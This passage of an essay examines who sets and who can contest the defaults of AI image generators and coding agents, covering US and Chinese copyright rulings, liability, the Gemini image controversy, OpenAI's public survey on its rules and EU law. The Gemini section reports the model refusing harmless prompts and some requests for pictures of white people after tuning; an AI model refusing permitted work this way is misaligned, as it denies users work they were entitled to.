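GenTune's results suggest that inspection saves time when people already know what they want to change. But people lose time when a system shows them choices they would happily have left alone. If a planner listed 200 open details of the hospital picture and the officer spent ten seconds on each, the review would take 33 minutes. GenTune generates a new set of pictures in about 30 seconds, so trying again will often be a better use of the officer's time.

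Important entries are also easy to miss in a long list. If a plan contains 40 assumptions and two of them matter to the requester, a requester who reads ten at random has about a 6 percent chance of seeing both. A shorter plan with those two at the top would work much better, but the system would have to judge what matters, and the requester couldn't easily check what it left out. Ranking by uncertainty alone would push the strongest defaults down the list, and ranking by the requester's interests would push down details that matter mainly to other people, such as how passwords are stored.

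ReComposer's participants coped by skipping questions, which worked because they could return to them later. Skipping questions works better for a picture than for a sign-in feature, because early choices about a sign-in feature are harder to undo.

A requester who reviewed every choice also couldn't be sure that the system would follow every decision. Yang and colleagues found that models follow long lists of requirements less reliably than short ones, so a requester who settled all 200 details would have to inspect the result again. By then, they would have done much of the work they meant to delegate by writing a short caption.

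## Responsibility for a default and ways to contest it

Only the person using a system can steer it. A hospital's communications officer who dislikes the doctor in a generated picture can type "a woman doctor" and try again. A nurse who notices that every brochure in the waiting room shows a male doctor can't edit the prompt. The nurse can only contest the choice, which means raising an objection with someone who must respond.

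Contesting a choice requires someone answerable for it, grounds for the objection and a duty to respond. Steering requires none of these, but it usually changes only one result and leaves the default in place for everyone else. Contesting a choice can change the default itself, and if the objection fails, the objector should at least receive a reason.

### Who may have a complaint

| Who | Possible complaint | Main obstacle |
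|---|---|---|
| A person depicted | A picture looks like them and shows something false | Finding the picture and proving the likeness |
| An artist | The system fills open details with something close to their work | Copyright protects particular works, not a manner of drawing |
| A user of the software | The app stores passwords carelessly | Users can't see the code |
| Members of a group, or the public | Pictures of doctors keep leaving some people out | One picture can't prove a pattern |

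American law gives some of these people very little protection. In July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law against realistic but false digital replicas of people because it considered existing protection inadequate. Artists can already sue, but they must point to a particular work. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from his art. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, the artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work. An artist whose general style has become a generator's default look would find similarity even harder to show.

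A complaint about a pattern needs evidence from many outputs. Suppose the nurse and the hospital agree that 60 percent of doctors are men, and the nurse suspects that the generator draws men far more often than that. If the nurse runs the caption 20 times and gets at least 18 men, the case is strong, because a generator that matched the 60 percent would do that in only about one of every 280 sets of 20 pictures. To run this test, the nurse needs access to the generator, and for the result to count, the hospital must accept 60 percent as the right reference. A single leaked password is harmful enough that an app's user needs no such statistics, but the user may not learn how the app stored it until after the leak.

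### Copyright's test of control

American copyright protects only human authorship, so protection for a generated picture depends on who determined its details. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on this after reviewing more than 10,000 public comments. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarises the test, under which copyright can protect an AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. Providing prompts isn't enough, but a person can meet the test if their own work remains perceptible in the output or if they creatively arrange or modify it.

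The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the US Copyright Office's examples, a picture of a cat in a robe. The picture contained things the prompt had specified, but the generator also supplied the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and a human hand that didn't belong there. Apart from the hand, these are ordinary details for a prompt to leave open. The Office concluded that a person who only writes prompts can't sufficiently control how the system turns them into a picture.

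Photographers also leave a lot to chance, but they can see the scene before pressing the shutter, while the officer who types a caption can't see the doctor until the generator has drawn one. The difference is smaller for someone who revises a prompt many times. The Office rejected the argument that repeated prompting amounts to authorship, reasoning that each attempt gives the requester more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. That reasoning is convincing when someone keeps retrying the same caption until they like the result, but less so when each revision settles another detail, because a prompt that ends up naming the cat's breed, pose and expression leaves much less open than the first one did.

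The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology", according to its report as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). The conclusion could therefore change if a generator followed long descriptions exactly.

An artist who gives an image generator a drawing has a stronger copyright claim than one who gives it only a prompt. For "Rose Enigma", the artist Kris Kashtanova gave a generator a hand-drawn illustration along with text prompts. The Copyright Alliance reports that the Copyright Office accepted the argument that people who supply their own work can foresee a limited range of results, whereas prompts start from an unknown point. The Office registered "Rose Enigma", but only for the human drawing that viewers could still perceive in the output. Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the system had added, such as the lifelike, three-dimensional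 nose and lips and the lighting in the background.

Under this approach, the officer would have very little claim to the hospital picture. Three labelled rectangles are probably too simple for copyright protection, and the generator supplied the doctor's face. If the officer had sketched the doctor leaning towards the patient, copyright could protect whatever parts of the sketch remained recognisable in the finished picture. Ada's animators would have a much stronger claim to her performance, because they drew and timed the movements that the model painted over.

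Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in court. He made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney and told the Office that he had revised his prompts at least 624 times. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, 2024). In August 2025, he asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* page lists no decision, and its latest entry is Allen's 16 January 2026 reply to the government's own motion.

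In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in a case about a picture of a young woman. A man named Li had made the picture with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger named Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted both until the picture suited him. It held that these choices reflected enough intellectual effort and personal expression to make him the author, and it awarded him 500 yuan. The court asked whether Li's choices showed in the picture as a whole, while the American office asks who determined a picture's particular expressive elements. A requester can therefore own details in China that nobody would own in the United States.

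### Why someone who isn't the author can still be responsible

It is tempting to infer that a requester who isn't the author of a detail isn't responsible for it either. The argument runs as follows:

1. Authors are the people who determine a work's details.
2. The requester didn't determine this detail.
3. People are responsible only for details they determined.
4. So the requester isn't responsible for this one.

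The third premise is false. A newspaper editor who prints a libellous letter is responsible for it, even though a reader wrote it. A restaurant that serves spoiled fish is responsible too, even though it didn't catch the fish. Both had a chance to check something and chose to pass it on to other people.

Copyright also has a different purpose. It determines who may stop others from copying a work and is meant to encourage creativity, while responsibility concerns who has to justify a choice, correct it or pay for the harm. Copyright is exclusive, so if one person owns it, others usually don't, but several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

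It would be unfair to blame the officer for a detail that nobody in that position could have foreseen or changed, and the inference is sound to that extent. But the officer has some control over the picture, both when writing the caption and when deciding whether to publish the result. The Copyright Office's test concerns control over how the system produces the picture. The officer couldn't determine the doctor's face in advance, but could look at it and choose another picture.

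That makes the officer responsible for problems a careful look would reveal, such as a patient who appears needlessly helpless. The officer is less responsible for the generator's habit of drawing male doctors, since no one can see that habit in a single picture. The developer can measure it over thousands of pictures and change it, so the developer should have to justify it. If the operator added the line that produced the habit, the operator should have to justify it too. The sign-in app's owner chose to offer accounts and collect passwords, so they owe users safe storage even if the coding agent picked the method. The agent's developer can also be at fault if the agent regularly picks an unsafe method.

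Courts are already considering developers' liability without treating them as authors. In December 2025, a federal court in New York allowed claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs to proceed in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. According to Sookman, these include trademark claims over outputs that used a famous publisher's name but contained none of its content. In such a case, the model has supplied a false source, which harms a publisher that did not write the prompt. The ruling establishes only that the claims are plausible enough to continue.

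Film studios are suing Midjourney on a related theory. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and Midjourney used that decision to try to narrow the studios' lawsuit. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios told the court in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The comparison with internet providers seems weakest for details the user left open. A provider carries the file its customer chose, but if a user asks for "a cartoon mouse" and a generator draws a famous one, the generator supplied the infringing part.

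### Public protest and the Gemini pictures

People without a legal claim can still protest in public, as players did over the faces in DLSS 5. In February 2024, a protest led Google to withdraw its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. The case shows how correcting one default can lead to a complaint about another.

Earlier image generators drew mostly white people when a prompt didn't mention ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that Gemini's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

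Gemini showed a range of people even when the request left no room for one. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Raghavan explained that the tuning hadn't accounted for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range, and that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing even harmless prompts. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused the generation of pictures of people on the Thursday of the week the images went viral. Raghavan published his explanation the next day.

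A prompt for "a doctor" leaves ethnicity open. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the historical setting largely determines it. A correction that checks only whether the prompt names an ethnicity will treat both prompts the same way. Google had changed the distribution of outputs for underspecified requests without reliably recognising which requests were underspecified.

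Google also didn't tell requesters about the correction when they typed a prompt. They could see that a soldier was implausible, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the training data, a rewritten prompt or a deliberate policy. Some therefore concluded that Google intended to exclude white people, and Raghavan had to deny it. A visible note such as "showing a range of people" would have identified the policy and given requesters something to switch off, though it wouldn't have made the soldiers accurate.

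The protest got a response within days, which few formal procedures could match. But the remedy was crude, since everyone, including users whose requests had worked well, lost the ability to generate pictures of people. Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return six months later, in August 2024, starting with paying users writing in English.

The protest also didn't settle what the default should be. In Balestri's 2026 audit, a later Gemini model drew almost only white people when the prompt left ethnicity open. The audit used a different model and can't show that the protest caused this. A requester who agreed with Google's original aim would now have good reason to complain, but these pictures look ordinary, so they are unlikely to go viral. Public protest works best against mistakes that anyone can recognise in a single screenshot, and a screenshot of an app wouldn't show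 that it never limits failed sign-ins.

### Asking the public about defaults

A developer can also ask people what they want before anyone protests. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to measure any one country's views precisely.

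Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking, without having read OpenAI's rules. Researchers had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then used OpenAI's written rules to rank the same answers.

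On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree 50 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often two participants agreed with each other, which would help show whether 80 percent is high. OpenAI also notes that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because of that training and not because the rules reflected their views.

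The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but reading responses by hand would be hard to do with many more people.

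OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. One result was a change to the rule on political persuasion. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The October version allows political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. Both versions forbid content designed to manipulate particular people or groups, so the new wording mainly clarifies what the old rule permitted. In the October examples, the model also offers to write an untargeted letter when it refuses a targeted one, whereas in the April example it only refused, but nothing connects that change to the survey.

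OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reports that many participants favoured more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. These are reasonable concerns, and OpenAI points out that people judging one answer at a time don't see risks that arise only when millions use the system. But the decisions also show that participants could inform the rules while the company decided whether to follow their views.

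OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy. The project was therefore a consultation, in which participants had no right to an individual answer. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so nobody could object to a default that it hadn't thought to include.

A new rule also doesn't guarantee new behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule OpenAI later reworded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent against Anthropic's constitution. Newer models have since replaced both, but a person who contests a default still needs to know whether the written rule is wrong or the model is breaking it.

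### Rights under European law

In European Union law, the clearest right to contest a system's decision belongs to the person the decision is about. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. A bank that automatically refuses a loan must therefore consider the applicant's objection.

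Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

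Neither right helps the nurse, whatever the starting date, because a generator that draws a male doctor for a brochure makes no decision about any particular person. A real doctor who resembled the picture might have a claim over their likeness. But EU law gives women doctors as a group no general right to be drawn in any particular proportion.

Users of the sign-in app are much better protected. The GDPR requires whoever decides why and how an app uses personal data, here the owner, to keep the data secure. Article 25 also requires the app, by default, to process only the personal data that each purpose needs. A user can complain to a national data protection authority, which must tell them the outcome, and can claim compensation for damage. The owner has these duties even if a coding agent wrote the app.

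A claim against the agent's developer is harder. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, among other harms. But under its recitals, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability. The directive therefore wouldn't cover the theft of passwords stored in readable form, or a stereotyped picture of a doctor, unless it led to a kind of damage the directive lists.

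European law thus protects people best when a default affects their own data, money or opportunities. It offers much less protection when the harm comes from a default being repeated across many pictures, none of which wrongs anyone in particular.

### Designing systems that people can contest

Researchers on "contestable AI" study how to let people object through the system itself instead of through courts and social media. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed this work in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) and identified five features of such systems: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people and outsiders scrutinise the system. Most of this research concerns decisions about individuals, so it needs some adapting to apply to defaults.

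An explanation alone gives an objector little to dispute. *Beyond Explainability* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2021) distinguishes explanations from justifications, which appeal to a standard outside the system. "Most doctors in the training pictures were men" explains a default. "Pictures for this hospital should resemble its staff" is an attempt to justify one, and an objector can argue for a different standard or show that the pictures don't meet this one. A developer that wants people to be able to contest its defaults should therefore publish both the standard it aims for and the results of its own measurements.

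The right to object also has to extend beyond customers. The officer can use a feedback button under a generated picture, but the nurse sees only a printed brochure. The hospital could print a contact address on the brochure and record which system and version made the picture. Someone at the hospital could then answer for that picture and pass complaints about a wider pattern to the developer. Passing them on is useful only if the developer has promised to reply, preferably by a set date and with reasons.

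A developer who corrects a default should test the correction on requests it shouldn't affect. Before releasing a change meant to vary the people an image generator shows for "a doctor", the developer should run it on "a Viking", "a portrait of my grandmother" and other prompts where context narrows the choice. A change that makes a coding agent limit failed sign-ins should leave intact any limit the owner has already set. Users would also need notice of the change, since an operator who had relied on the old default might object to the new one.

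Letting people contest defaults costs money, and a developer can't hold a hearing over every small detail, such as the folds of a curtain. Whether a default warrants one should depend on how many people it affects, how serious the harm is and whether those people can avoid it. Password storage would qualify even if nobody had complained, because the people at risk can't see how their passwords are stored.

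### Developer-set, plural and public defaults

A developer has good reasons to set defaults itself. It can test them on far more requests than any user sees, and it employs people who know why a fast hash is unsafe for passwords. A fixed default is also easier for operators to plan around than one that varies with public opinion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that written rules also make it more accountable, because people can point to a passage when the model's behaviour surprises them and the company has to make changes openly.

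The argument from expertise is convincing for password storage, where specialists largely agree on what is safe, but much weaker for the gender of a doctor in a generated image. An engineer can measure how often a generator draws doctors as women, but has no special authority on whether women's share should match the workforce or equal men's. OpenAI accepts a similar point when it writes that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, and if that is true, technical skill can't settle them either.

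For a default to be consistent, someone must set it and announce changes, but this needn't be the developer. A medical association could choose the reference for pictures of doctors, and the developer could apply it as consistently as one it chose itself.

Written rules help with accountability only if they exist and cover the detail in dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba as of November 2025. OpenAI had released its own into the public domain, with a public history of changes. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment, but they have no vote and no independent body to appeal to.

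Public control would address that last problem but create others. A majority might choose pictures that a minority finds demeaning, or vote against a security measure because it slows down signing in. Few people would study enough examples to form a considered view, and whoever wrote the questions would still have a lot of influence. These are stronger objections to settling every default by vote than to giving an affected group the right to propose a change and receive a reasoned answer, or to letting an outside body review the company's refusal.

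OpenAI has also raised the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting different values. One user could choose pictures that match the local workforce, and another could choose pictures that show each group equally. This would satisfy more requesters than any single default, but it wouldn't protect people who see the pictures but didn't choose the setting. Offering several defaults also makes little sense for password storage, where users need the same protection whatever the owner's values. And most requesters would probably never open the settings, so the developer would still have to pick a default for them. If it picked by language or location, it would sometimes guess wrong.
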